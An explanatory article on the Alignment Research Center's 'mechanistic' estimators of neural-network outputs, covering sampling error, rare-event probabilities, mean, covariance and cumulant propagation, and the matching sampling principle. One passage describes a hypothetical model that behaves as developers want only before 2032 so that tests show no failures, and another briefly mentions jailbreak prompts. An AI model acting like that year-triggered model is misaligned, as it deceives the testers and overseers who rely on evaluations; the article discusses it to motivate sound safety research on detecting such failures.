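# What makes a neural-network estimator "mechanistic": distribution fitting, sampling and competing definitions

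## The estimation problem and the disputed word

An estimator is an algorithm that approximates a quantity, here usually a neural network's average output over some distribution of inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the outputs. Other methods use the network's parameters to calculate, one layer at a time, roughly what distribution its internal values follow, without running it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, calls these methods "mechanistic". Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside neural networks, mostly use the word for something else, and ARC has no definition that an outsider could apply.

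### The network and its average

The standard test case is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind of feedforward network, which passes a list of numbers through a series of layers with no loops. Each hidden layer multiplies its input by a grid of numbers, the weights, so that every neuron receives a weighted sum of everything in the layer before. Each neuron then applies a simple function to its sum, usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The results are the layer's activations, which change with every input while the weights stay the same.

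An MLP with two hidden layers computes

M(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁ x)),

where x is the input and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the three grids of weights.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study a simple version of the estimation problem, where the task is to estimate the average of a network's output M(x) over random inputs. Every layer has n neurons. The weights are drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, which keeps activations from exploding or dying out across layers. Each of the n input numbers is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and variance 1. One of their main test networks has four hidden layers of 256 neurons, for a total of 327,680 untrained weights.

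A network's average output can differ from its output at the average input. If a single ReLU neuron receives an input drawn from a standard normal distribution, the average input is 0 and ReLU(0) is 0, but the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, because ReLU sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For one neuron, this average is an easy integral. After a few layers, the neurons share inputs and their activations depend on one another, so the exact calculation is typically intractable.

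The estimator receives the weights of one particular network and has to output a value for that network, averaged over inputs. A large body of theory instead holds the input fixed and averages over random choices of the weights, which yields facts about networks in general.

An average output can also be an expected loss or a probability, depending on the last step of the computation. If that step scores the network's mistakes, the average is the expected loss, which training is meant to reduce. If it outputs 1 when some event happens and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of that event. Most of the safety interest is in estimating such probabilities.

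### Sampling, error and budget

Monte Carlo sampling draws N random inputs, runs the network on each and averages the results. If a single run has variance σ² over the choice of input, the mean of N independent runs has variance σ²/N, so its typical error is σ/√N. An estimate ten times as accurate therefore needs a hundred times as many runs. But the formula holds for any network, provided σ² is finite, and using it requires no understanding of the network.

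AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, the documentation for a 2026 contest based on ARC's version of this task, estimates the computation needed for a network with 8 layers of 256 neurons. One run takes about a million floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic). Accuracy of 1% requires roughly 10,000 runs, or about 10 billion FLOPs.

Researchers compare estimators by mean squared error, which is the squared gap between the estimate and the true value, averaged over many trials. For sampling with N runs, this is σ²/N. Wu and colleagues divide the error by σ², so sampling with N runs scores exactly 1/N, and an estimator with a normalised error of one in a million is as accurate as sampling with a million runs. Their trials cover every output neuron of five random networks, and they approximate the true values by brute force, using about 17 billion runs.

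A score like this means little without a compute budget, the amount of arithmetic an estimator may use, because sampling can reach any accuracy if it runs long enough. The useful comparison is therefore between two methods' errors at the same budget, or the budgets they need to reach the same error.

### Events that sampling misses

The square-root law looks tolerable for ordinary averages but is close to useless for rare events. If an event has a true probability of one in a billion and the budget is 100,000 runs, the expected number of occurrences is 0.0001. In about 9,999 out of 10,000 such experiments, the event never occurs and the estimate is zero. In the remaining one, it occurs once and the estimate is one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times too high. The estimates are correct when averaged over all the experiments, but that doesn't help someone who runs only one.

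When an event has a small probability p, estimating p from N samples has a mean squared error of about p/N, while guessing zero has a squared error of p². Guessing zero is therefore more accurate once p falls below about 1/N. In the example, its squared error is smaller by a factor of ten thousand.

Squared error is also a weak measure here, since a guess of zero requires no knowledge and still gets a tiny error. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) therefore scores methods on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so an error by a factor of a thousand counts the same however small the numbers are. Wu and Hilton worked with small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) and a budget of 65,536 runs, and chose output words whose true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They point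 out that the sample mean is almost always zero when the true probability is well below 1/N, so it cannot distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰.

The difference matters mainly because of distribution shift. The inputs a system receives in use differ from those in its tests, and a failure that was extremely rare under the old inputs can be common under the new ones. Sometimes an adversary arranges the shift, as with "jailbreak" prompts that get language models to produce forbidden output.

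In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) describes a model that infers the year from its input, behaves as its developers want if the year is before 2032, and does something completely different otherwise. Tests will show a failure rate of zero. To see the failure, testers would need an input that looks like it comes from 2032 or later. A newspaper article with an altered date probably won't work, because a capable model could detect the inconsistencies. A white-box method, which uses the weights or activations as well as the inputs and outputs, might find the branch in the computation without such an input.

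Hilton hopes that a good estimator would require less of testers. They could randomise the details they are unsure of, such as the name of the president, until some tiny fraction of the documents is convincing, and the estimator would register that fraction. Developers could then train the model to bring the estimate down. Ordinary training doesn't give them this option. As the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, ordinary training may never sample the dangerous event, and the finished model then takes no account of it.

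A member of Hilton's audience asked why the probability of catastrophe on ordinary inputs should be a good guide to its probability on adversarial ones. Hilton answered that adversarial training, in which developers search for bad inputs and train on them, has the same difficulty because developers still have to think of plausible situations. He was not sure this was a very good answer. I think he was right to concede that the difficulty remains, although the estimator reduces it. Testers need to find only a distribution that contains a bad input, which is easier than finding the input itself, but they can still fail.

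The case for looking inside the network rests on examples such as one in *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 post from the Alignment Research Center. Suppose a detector raises an alarm only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. The probability of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling alarms directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs. This shortcut depends on knowing the structure, and if the conditions are linked, the answer could be badly wrong. It also still uses random runs to measure each condition, so whether it counts as mechanistic depends on how the word is defined.

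Nobody has this kind of knowledge about real systems. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the organisation's executive director, gives the example of the rate at which the language model GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems. Anyone with access can measure that rate by running the model, but nobody can predict it by analysing how the model works. The post argues that this matters for safety because people who don't know why a network succeeds can't tell which change of inputs will make it fail.

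### What "mechanistic" is supposed to rule out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sets three requirements for its estimators. An estimator must take no longer than sampling, up to a constant factor; its squared error must be no larger than sampling's; and it must be mechanistic. ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such estimators exist, given suitable short advice about the network. Proofs or experiments can settle whether an estimator meets the time and error requirements, but ARC says it has no formal definition of "mechanistic". The conjecture depends on this third requirement because ordinary sampling already meets the other two.

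The gap has not closed since. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher writing for himself warns readers that they will not come away with a complete sense of the concept. Hilton is more comfortable with this. He says ARC can classify most cases with some confidence and meets very few borderline ones, though he grants that other people could not yet check those verdicts against a definition. Agreement within a small group that works together every day is some evidence that its members share a concept, but it gives an outsider no way to settle a case on which its members disagree.

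The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treats whether a method is "mechanistic" as a separate question from how accurate it is. *AlgZoo*, ARC's post about very small networks, considers a model that has to pick one of ten numbers. Before any analysis, one might estimate the model's accuracy at 10%. The post counts that guess as a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one, and uses mean squared error for a given amount of compute to measure how crude it is.

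It is also unclear how close ARC's sense of "mechanistic" is to that of interpretability researchers. ARC previously used the word "heuristic", and switched because "mechanistic" seemed to convey the goal slightly better. Wu and colleagues justify the newer word by saying that their methods reason about a network's mechanisms "in much the same way" as mechanistic interpretability does. In its contest documentation, AIcrowd distinguishes mechanistic estimation from mechanistic interpretability, which it describes as understanding what neurons represent. A listener asked Hilton how ARC's meaning differs from the usual one, which the listener took to involve tracing a path through a graph of the network's connections. Hilton replied that some of ARC's algorithms use polynomial approximations instead, and that he didn't know whether a graph was hidden somewhere in them.

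Whether an estimator counts as "mechanistic" can now affect who wins prize money from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). The label does not affect the contest's leaderboard. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is Now Open* invites sampling, white-box analysis and mixtures of the two, all under one shared compute budget. But ARC also awards separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 at its discretion, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) state a preference for "mechanistic" ideas and less interest in methods that rely heavily on sampling. The guidelines make an exception for clever sampling methods based on interesting observations about structure.

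Four views of the word are in play:

- On ARC's view, a method is mechanistic if it deduces its estimate from the network's structure and never assumes that the cases it has not checked resemble those it has.
- On the view common in interpretability research, a method is mechanistic if it explains how the network's components cause its behaviour, usually in terms that a person can understand.
- On a simpler view, a method is mechanistic if it does no random sampling.
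- On the most permissive view, a method earns the name by putting the network's structure to use, whether or not it also samples.

The "no sampling" view first appears in *Competing with sampling*, where the Alignment Research Center offers it as a rule of thumb for recognising deductive methods and, in the same sentence, calls it "not entirely correct". It is not entirely correct because, according to *A Mike's-Eye View*, an estimator may use chance to decide which parts of a system to examine closely, as long as it does not then assume that the unexamined parts look the same.

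## How estimators that fit a distribution to each layer work

Mean propagation, covariance propagation and cumulant propagation work through a network one layer at a time without running it. At each layer, they calculate a short summary of how the activations vary across inputs, using only the previous layer's summary and the weights in between. The final layer's summary contains the estimate. In the standard test case, the only information the calculation uses about the inputs is that they are independent and standard normal.

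The three methods differ in how much the summary contains. Mean propagation keeps the average of each neuron. Covariance propagation adds the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Cumulant propagation also includes dependence among three or more neurons. Longer summaries account for more of the dependence between neurons but take more arithmetic.

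### Mean propagation

The simplest setting is an arithmetic circuit, which combines input numbers and constants by addition and multiplication, one step at a time. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out mean and covariance propagation for circuits of this kind with independent standard normal inputs. Mean propagation gives every step of the circuit an estimated mean:

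- An input gets 0, and a constant gets its own value.
- A sum gets the sum of the two means.
- A product gets the product of the two means.

The rule for sums is exact because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. The rule for products is exact only when the two factors are uncorrelated, but mean propagation applies it to every product. This is the presumption of independence, which means treating two quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection between them.

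Estimating the mean of a product by multiplying the means of its inputs fails even for a square. If z is standard normal, z² has a mean of 1, but a circuit computes z² by multiplying z by itself, so the estimate is 0 × 0 = 0.

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center gives an example with true-or-false inputs, each true half the time:

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃)

Each bracket is true with probability 1/4, so mean propagation multiplies 1/4 by 1/4 and gets 1/16. But the output is true exactly when all three inputs are true, which has probability 1/8. The estimate is half the true value because both brackets contain x₂. If one bracket is true, x₂ is true, so the other bracket is true with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4.

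Presuming independence sometimes looks harmless. SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles data into 256 bits, reuses the same bits repeatedly in its internal steps. Christiano and colleagues point out that treating every step's inputs as independent still gives the sensible answer that each output bit has a 50% chance of being 1. Cryptographers work hard to remove any pattern that would upset this estimate. Nobody does the same for an ordinary circuit, and Christiano and colleagues claim only that mean propagation should usually beat a guess of zero, though they can't prove it.

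### Covariance propagation

For any two quantities X and Y, the mean of the product is

E[XY] = E[X] E[Y] + Cov(X, Y),

so an estimator that has the right covariance gets the mean of a product exactly right. Covariance propagation keeps a running table of covariances for this purpose.

In the AND circuit, 1 stands for true and 0 for false, so AND is multiplication. Each input has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4. The brackets x₁x₂ and x₂x₃ share x₂, and their covariance is 1/16. Adding this to the product of their means, which is also 1/16, gives the true value of 1/8.

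Filling in the table takes one further presumption. When the circuit multiplies X by Y, the method has to work out how the product varies with every other quantity Z. The exact answer is

Cov(XY, Z) = E[X] Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y] Cov(X, Z) + (a three-way term),

where the three-way term measures dependence among X, Y and Z that no pair shows by itself. Covariance propagation sets this term to zero. That is correct if X, Y and Z follow a joint normal distribution (also called a multivariate normal or Gaussian), but nothing in the circuit guarantees that they do.

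A simple example of three-way dependence is two independent standard normal inputs, z₁ and z₂, together with their product z₁z₂. No two of these quantities are correlated. A circuit that multiplies z₁z₂ by z₁ and then by z₂ computes z₁²z₂², which has an average of 1, but covariance propagation estimates an average of 0.

Christiano and colleagues tried covariance propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, and found that its estimates were often much more reasonable than those from means alone. But they warn that it is easy to construct circuits on which it does worse than no estimate at all.

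The table has an entry for every pair of steps, so it grows with the square of the circuit's size. A version that needs less computation keeps only the pairs on a supplied list and treats all other pairs as independent. The list is a simple case of what ARC calls advice (π), a formal string that describes structure in the network. Leaving out terms can produce impossible estimates. When Christiano and colleagues tracked only selected terms, they found that the method could estimate a negative average for the square of a real number.

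### The general scheme: deduce, then project

Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, describes a wider class of methods to which covariance propagation belongs. This is Gabriel Wu's undergraduate thesis; the Wu of Wu and colleagues is Wilson Wu. A deduction-projection estimator alternates between exact calculation and simplification. To build one for a neural network, its designer chooses a family of simple distributions, a measure of how close two distributions are, and a procedure for finding the member of the family closest to any given distribution. The estimator then runs as follows:

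1. Start with the distribution of the inputs.
2. Work out the distribution that the next operation in the network would produce if the current model were exactly right. This is the deduction step.
3. Replace the result with the closest member of the simple family. This is the projection step.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last layer, then report the mean of the final distribution.

Without step 3, the calculation would be exact, so all the error comes from the projections. It would also usually be infeasible, because the distributions become more complicated with every layer.

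In covariance propagation the simple family is the multivariate normal distributions, each of which is fixed by its means and covariances. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a distribution P with density p and an approximation Q with density q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = E[log p(x) − log q(x)], averaged over x drawn from P.

The divergence is zero when Q equals P, and it is large when Q gives low density to values that P often produces.

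Finding the closest normal distribution turns out to be simple. Only the log q(x) term depends on the choice of Q. If P has mean μ and variance σ², and Q is normal with mean m and variance s², the average of −log q(x) is

½ log(2πs²) + (σ² + (μ − m)²) / (2s²).

This is smallest when m = μ and s² = σ². With many neurons, the closest normal distribution likewise has the same means and covariances as P. Projection therefore requires only these means and covariances, with no search over distributions.

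ReLU sends all negative values to exactly zero, and a normal distribution gives no probability to any single point. Strictly speaking, the KL divergence from a ReLU's output to any normal distribution is therefore infinite, so none is closest. But the expression above still has a finite minimum, and matching the mean and covariance reaches it. The algorithms match the two directly and never calculate a divergence.

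A projection can also discard the information that determines the output. Suppose one layer passes on its input x and a scrambled bit calculated from x, and the next layer recalculates the bit and outputs 1 if the two copies agree. They always agree, so the true average output is 1. But a normal distribution, or any other simple family, can't represent how the bit depends on x. After the projection, the bit looks like a coin toss, so the estimate is 1/2.

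### Passing a normal distribution through a network

The estimator can calculate exactly how the weights change the mean and covariance. If a layer's activations have mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying them by the weight matrix W gives weighted sums with mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. These formulas hold for any distribution. If the network also adds a constant to each neuron's weighted sum, the constants shift the mean but do not change the covariance.

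The ReLU step uses the normal model. If z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

E[ReLU(z)] = μ Φ(μ/σ) + σ φ(μ/σ),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, this gives the familiar 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A companion formula gives the average square,

E[ReLU(z)²] = (μ² + σ²) Φ(μ/σ) + μσ φ(μ/σ),

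and subtracting the squared mean from it leaves the variance. Wu and colleagues trace analytic means and variances of this kind to a 1999 paper by Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton, so the technique is much older than ARC's name for it.

The covariance of two neurons after ReLU is harder to calculate, because the average of ReLU(z₁)ReLU(z₂) involves the two-dimensional version of Φ, which has no closed form. Gabriel Wu describes two methods: calculating the two-dimensional integral numerically for each pair, or applying ReLU to one neuron at a time and projecting back to a normal distribution after each. The second method needs only the one-dimensional formulas, and it multiplies each pair's old covariance by the two neurons' probabilities of being positive. Wu prefers numerical integration, which he expects to be more accurate and more efficient.

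Covariance propagation computes all these numbers from the weights, without using any recorded activations. Other methods fit the same kind of normal distribution to activations recorded while the network runs on sampled inputs. The resulting distributions may be similar.

### A small network worked in full

Consider a network with one standard normal input x that computes

h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x), y = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

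One of h₁ and h₂ is always zero and the other equals |x|, so h₁ + h₂ = |x| and y is the amount by which |x| exceeds 1. The true mean of y is therefore 2 × [φ(1) − (1 − Φ(1))] = 2 × (0.2420 − 0.1587), or about 0.167.

**Mean propagation** keeps only the means and runs them through the network as though they were an input. The mean of x is 0, so h₁ and h₂ both get ReLU(0) = 0. The last neuron then receives 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The resulting estimate is that y is always zero, but y is positive on about a third of inputs.

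**Normal fits without covariance.** From the ReLU formulas, h₁ has mean 0.399, average square 0.5 and variance 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341, and h₂ has the same. The last neuron therefore receives a mean of 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.202. If h₁ and h₂ were independent, the variances would add up to 0.682, for a standard deviation of 0.826. Applying the formula for the mean of a ReLU once more gives

−0.202 × 0.403 + 0.826 × 0.387 = 0.238,

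which is 43% too high. Wu and colleagues also use the name "mean propagation", but for a method that keeps one extra number per layer, the average variance of its neurons. Their version gives 0.238 on this network.

**Covariance propagation.** Since h₁ and h₂ are never positive together, their product is always zero and their covariance is 0 − 0.399² = −0.159. The variance of the sum falls to 0.682 − 2 × 0.159 = 0.363, and the standard deviation to 0.603. The estimate becomes

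−0.202 × 0.369 + 0.603 × 0.377 = 0.153,

which is about 8% too low.

The remaining error comes entirely from the last projection. The mean of −0.202 and the variance of 0.363 are exact, because x is normal and every step before that projection is exact. But the true distribution of |x| − 1 has no values below −1 and has a long tail on the right. The normal distribution that replaces it is symmetric and gives about 9% probability to values below −1.

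Sampling would need roughly 640 runs to match this accuracy. The variance of y is about 0.123, so the typical error of N runs is √(0.123/N), which falls to 0.0138, the error of covariance propagation, at about N = 640. On a network this small, 640 runs take almost no compute, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is more efficient. Sampling also keeps improving with more runs, whereas covariance propagation always gives 0.153, and a better estimate would require a longer summary.

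### Cumulant propagation

Cumulants continue the sequence that starts with the mean and the covariance. The first-order cumulant κ(X) is the mean of X, and the second-order cumulant κ(X, Y) is the covariance of X and Y. The third-order cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is the three-way term that covariance propagation sets to zero. One can define it as whatever is left of the average of XYZ after accounting for the means and the pairs:

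E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X, Y, Z).

For z₁, z₂ and z₁z₂ in the earlier example, every term except the last is zero and κ(z₁, z₂, z₁z₂) = 1, so a method that keeps third-order cumulants gets the right answer. Higher orders follow the same pattern. A normal distribution has zero cumulants from the third order up, so the size of these cumulants in another distribution shows how far it is from normal.

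Wu and colleagues' algorithm keeps cumulants up to a chosen maximum order K. It starts from the cumulants of the inputs, where every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0. Carrying the cumulants through the weights is straightforward but takes a lot of computation. Each neuron in the next layer is a weighted sum of neurons in the layer before, so each third-order cumulant in the next layer is a weighted sum of third-order cumulants from the layer before, with three weights multiplied together in each term. In the basic version, the arithmetic per layer grows as n^(K+1), where n is the number of neurons in a layer.

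ReLU is the obstacle, because the rules for cumulants cover sums and products and ReLU is neither. The solution is to approximate ReLU by a polynomial, which consists of sums and products. Hermite polynomials are a convenient set of building blocks:

He₀(z) = 1, He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, and so on.

When z is standard normal, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. Each coefficient in the approximation is therefore a separate calculation, and stopping the series at any degree leaves the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error. Up to degree two, the series for ReLU is

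ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5 z + 0.199 (z² − 1).

At z = 2 the series gives 1.997 against a true value of 2, and at z = −1 it gives −0.10 against 0. At z = 3 it is too high by about 0.5, but a standard normal variable is rarely that large. A neuron with a different mean and variance gets its own series, centred and scaled to match.

With this series, the covariance of two neurons after ReLU becomes a sum of powers of their covariance before it. Write C for the covariance before ReLU, and a₁, a₂, a₃ and b₁, b₂, b₃ for numbers that come from the two neurons' Hermite series. If the neurons' inputs are jointly normal, the covariance after ReLU is

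a₁b₁C + a₂b₂C²/2 + a₃b₃C³/6 + …

a₁ and b₁ are the two neurons' probabilities of being positive, so the first term alone is the one-at-a-time rule. In the worked network, C is −1 because h₁ receives x and h₂ receives −x. The series is then −0.25 + 0.080 + 0 + 0.007 + …, which converges to the exact covariance of −0.159.

For K = 2, Wu and colleagues use only the first term for pairs of different neurons. This would be a poor choice for the worked network, because a covariance of −0.25 lowers the final estimate to about 0.088. But their networks are wide and random, so the covariance between two different neurons is typically around 1/√n. With 256 neurons, that is about 1/16, so C² is about 1/256 and the later terms have little effect.

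The variance of a single neuron doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so cutting the series short for variances would leave an error in every neuron at any width. For example, the same series with C = 1 gives the variance of h₁, and its first term is 0.25, but the true value is 0.341. Wu and colleagues avoid this error by taking Hermite series of powers of ReLU, such as ReLU(z)², as well as of ReLU itself. At K = 2, this gives the same exact variances as the formulas for a normal variable. At higher orders, it handles the cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, they also keep one extra number that sums up the largest terms of the next order, which is why their mean propagation includes an average variance.

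Higher cumulants then correct the mean. For a neuron whose input has third cumulant κ₃ and fourth cumulant κ₄, the mean after ReLU is

(the normal formula) + a₃κ₃/6 + a₄κ₄/24 + …

In the worked network, the input to the last neuron has κ₃ = 0.218, which reflects the long right-hand tail, and a₃ = 0.348. The correction of about 0.0126 raises the estimate from 0.153 to 0.165, compared with a true value of 0.167. By the same calculation as before, sampling would need around 90,000 runs to come as close.

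Adding more terms doesn't always improve the estimate. Adding the fourth cumulant alone takes it back down to 0.158, and a later term, which involves κ₃ squared, almost exactly cancels that drop. Wu and colleagues similarly report that raising K can make the estimates worse in narrow networks.

K also determines how much computation is needed. According to Wu and colleagues' operation counts, their mean propagation takes about as much computation as two runs of the network, and covariance propagation at width 256 takes as much as several hundred. From the third order up, they can store the highest-order cumulants in a compressed form, which saves a factor of about n in wide networks without changing the result.

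Cumulant propagation fits the deduction-projection scheme only loosely. Gabriel Wu notes that beyond the second order it can't be neatly interpreted as projecting onto a family of distributions. Only normal distributions and single fixed values have cumulants that are all zero from some order onward, so a list of cumulants that stops at the third or any later order doesn't describe a distribution. The algorithm carries forward approximations of some of the true distribution's cumulants.

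Stopping at a low order also requires that the large cumulants be the low-order ones. This tends to be true with random weights, because each neuron adds up many weakly related contributions whose sum is close to normal, but training can change it. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers networks with one very wide hidden layer and trained output weights. It does not expect cumulant propagation to work there, because in the worst case the weights make some high-order cumulants the largest. ARC proposes instead to treat the network's output, before the last activation function, as a polynomial in the inputs and to use that polynomial's Hermite coefficients as advice. When the post appeared in 2025, ARC had not found an efficient way to sum the terms that those coefficients produce.

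## The view that mechanistic means deductive

ARC counts mean, covariance and cumulant propagation as mechanistic because their estimates are deduced from the network's structure. Sampling is inductive, since it involves checking some inputs and generalising to the rest.

In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that if a network's average output is 0.7, something about the network makes it 0.7. A mechanistic estimate comes from finding that reason, whereas a sampled estimate comes from inferring that some reason exists. According to Hilton, when one run gives a large output, people who sample assume that whatever made it large is also present on other inputs, though they have not identified it. ARC's definition rules out this step by requiring anyone who generalises from one input to another to explain why the output should carry over.

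### A hundred inputs that all give 1

The Alignment Research Center illustrates the rule with an extreme case. A network takes n bits as input. Mean propagation suggests that its average output is 0 and reveals nothing else about its structure. Someone then runs the network on a hundred inputs, and it outputs 1 every time.

Sampling gives an estimate of 1, the mean of the hundred outputs. According to ARC, a mechanistic estimator should return 100/2ⁿ. Of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, it counts the hundred checked ones as 1 and leaves the others at 0, because no known structure connects them to the hundred. With n = 100, the estimate is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

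This seems to ignore good evidence. Suppose the network can only output 0 or 1, and the hundred inputs are a random sample. If the true average were 0.97 or lower, all hundred outputs would be 1 less than 5% of the time. The average is therefore very likely close to 1, and the mechanistic estimate is wrong by almost as much as it could be. ARC accepts that random choice makes the hundred inputs typical with high probability, so treating them as typical is not a blind assumption.

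ARC replies that if the network really always outputs 1, there is a short explanation of why. For example, the last layer might multiply everything by zero and then add 1. ARC lets the estimator return exactly 1 only if the estimator is given such an explanation as advice, in which case it doesn't need to run the network.

The reply rests on a general belief that striking patterns in a computation always have a structural cause. Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, notes in *Returning to ARC* that the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". Christiano gives the example of a search algorithm that analysis predicts will succeed 1% of the time but that succeeds 99% of the time. He says that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the computation well enough for their analysis to roughly match the experiment. He thinks neural networks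 are very likely the same in kind, only much more complicated. But the cases he cites come mostly from mathematics and physics, and he says that ARC can't yet explain even the tiny AlgZoo networks.

Even if Christiano is right, 100/2ⁿ is a bad estimate for someone who has run the hundred inputs and has no explanation, and that person should rely on the sample average instead. ARC's rule is easier to defend as a test of whether anyone has explained the average than as a guide to what to believe before someone has.

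### The matching sampling principle

The rule alone promises nothing about accuracy, since an estimator can obey it and return 100/2ⁿ. The promise comes from the matching sampling principle, which ARC first states in a simple form that it then has to repair. Write θ for a network's weights, M_θ for the network with those weights, π for the advice and G for the estimator. The tolerance ε sets how accurate the estimate must be. The principle says that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there is advice π no longer than about the size of θ, such that for every ε above zero:

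1. G takes at most about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. The squared error is small enough: (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² Var[M_θ(x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the mean squared error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs and must be as accurate as sampling with that many runs usually is. The word "about" omits constant factors, which can be large in practice.

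The estimator is chosen before the weights θ and has to work for every network of a given architecture, so it can't be tailored to one set of weights. Any information specific to those weights has to come from θ itself or from the advice. The advice is chosen before ε and can't depend on it, so the same string has to work for every compute budget.

The network that always outputs 1 is a severe test because its variance is zero, so the second condition allows no error. Only an estimate of exactly 1 passes, so an estimate of 100/2ⁿ fails. The principle can therefore hold for this network only if suitable advice exists.

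ARC limits the advice to about the size of the weights for two reasons. It hopes to learn the advice while the network trains, which would be slow if the advice were much larger than the network. It also thinks that any object's structure should have a compact description. ARC argues that it would be an outrageous coincidence for an object to have far more non-redundant structure than its own size.

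"Every architecture" includes arbitrary computer programs, since θ could be the code of a program that is forced to stop after a million steps. Under the principle, a single estimator can handle every such program, given advice about it. ARC points out that solving this case would solve all the others, because a program can simulate any network.

### Advice that states the answer

The simple form of the principle has a loophole, because the advice could be the network's average output, which the estimator would only have to read out. That would take almost no time and make no error beyond rounding, but it would explain nothing. A definition of "mechanistic" might exclude this trick, but ARC doesn't have one.

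ARC closes the loophole by asking many questions instead of one. The network now takes two inputs, a context c and the usual x, and the estimator has to give the average output over x for a context chosen at random. The advice may depend on the weights but not on the context. In the new version, the second condition becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]],

where E_c is an average over contexts and E_x an average over the ordinary inputs.

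A table of answers won't fit in the advice if there are enough contexts. With 40-bit contexts, the table would need about a trillion entries, while the network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons has only 327,680 weights. To do well on most contexts, the advice has to contain something that applies across them, and a description of the network's structure is the natural candidate. The repair doesn't help when there are few enough contexts for the advice to list every answer.

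The error condition averages over contexts because requiring accuracy on every context would be too strict. A context might be the code of a program that the network runs, and the estimator would then have to analyse even the most misleading program with no advice about it.

Networks with random weights are a special case of the repaired principle in which the weights are the context, so the advice has nothing left to describe and can be empty. The principle has the most support in this case. Wu and colleagues prove that cumulant propagation matches sampling on wide random MLPs of fixed depth, though the proof covers polynomial activation functions and not ReLU. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports estimators competitive with sampling for several other random problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is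 true. These results are little evidence about whether good advice exists for trained networks, since none of them uses advice.

### Why matching sampling might lead to beating it

ARC's argument for the principle starts from the idea that a surprising average must come from structure, luck or both. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 0 or 1. Mean propagation predicts an average of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a gap this size can't be luck if the outputs behave like separate coin tosses. Sampling detects the gap after about 10,000 runs, when its typical error is 0.005. A mechanistic estimator has to detect it without sampling, and ARC describes two ways to do this.

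Parts of the circuit may reuse the same inputs, as the two brackets of the AND circuit did. The estimator can then use advice describing the reuse to correct its answer without running the circuit.

Alternatively, only ten of the hundred bits may affect the output. That leaves 1,024 distinct cases, and if each is a coin toss, an average of 0.49 could easily arise by chance. The advice only has to identify the ten bits that matter, because the 49% needs no further explanation. The estimator runs all 1,024 cases and gets the average exactly, while sampling with 1,024 runs has a typical error of about 0.016, larger than the 0.01 gap between 0.49 and 0.5. Running the circuit this way is compatible with deduction because the estimator never extends a result to a case it hasn't covered.

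With only 512 runs, the estimator checks 512 cases and counts each of the others as 0.5. Its mean squared error is 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for sampling. This fourfold advantage is the smallest at any budget in the example. With 32 runs the advantage is about 33-fold, because 0.5 was already a good guess, and with 1,024 runs the mechanistic estimator's error is zero.

ARC claims only to match sampling because of the middle of that range. When most of the remaining uncertainty is luck, an explanation can't remove it, and the estimator has to go through cases one by one, much as a sampler does.

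ARC nevertheless expects an estimator that matches sampling on every network to beat it by a wide margin on trained ones. For a given number of runs, sampling's error depends only on the variance of the output, so a network full of regularities is no easier to sample than a patternless one with the same variance. A mechanistic estimator gains from every regularity that the advice describes. If it can match sampling on networks with little structure, it should do better on trained networks, which have a lot. ARC limits this claim to cases where ε is not tiny, because at very fine tolerances the patternless details matter again.

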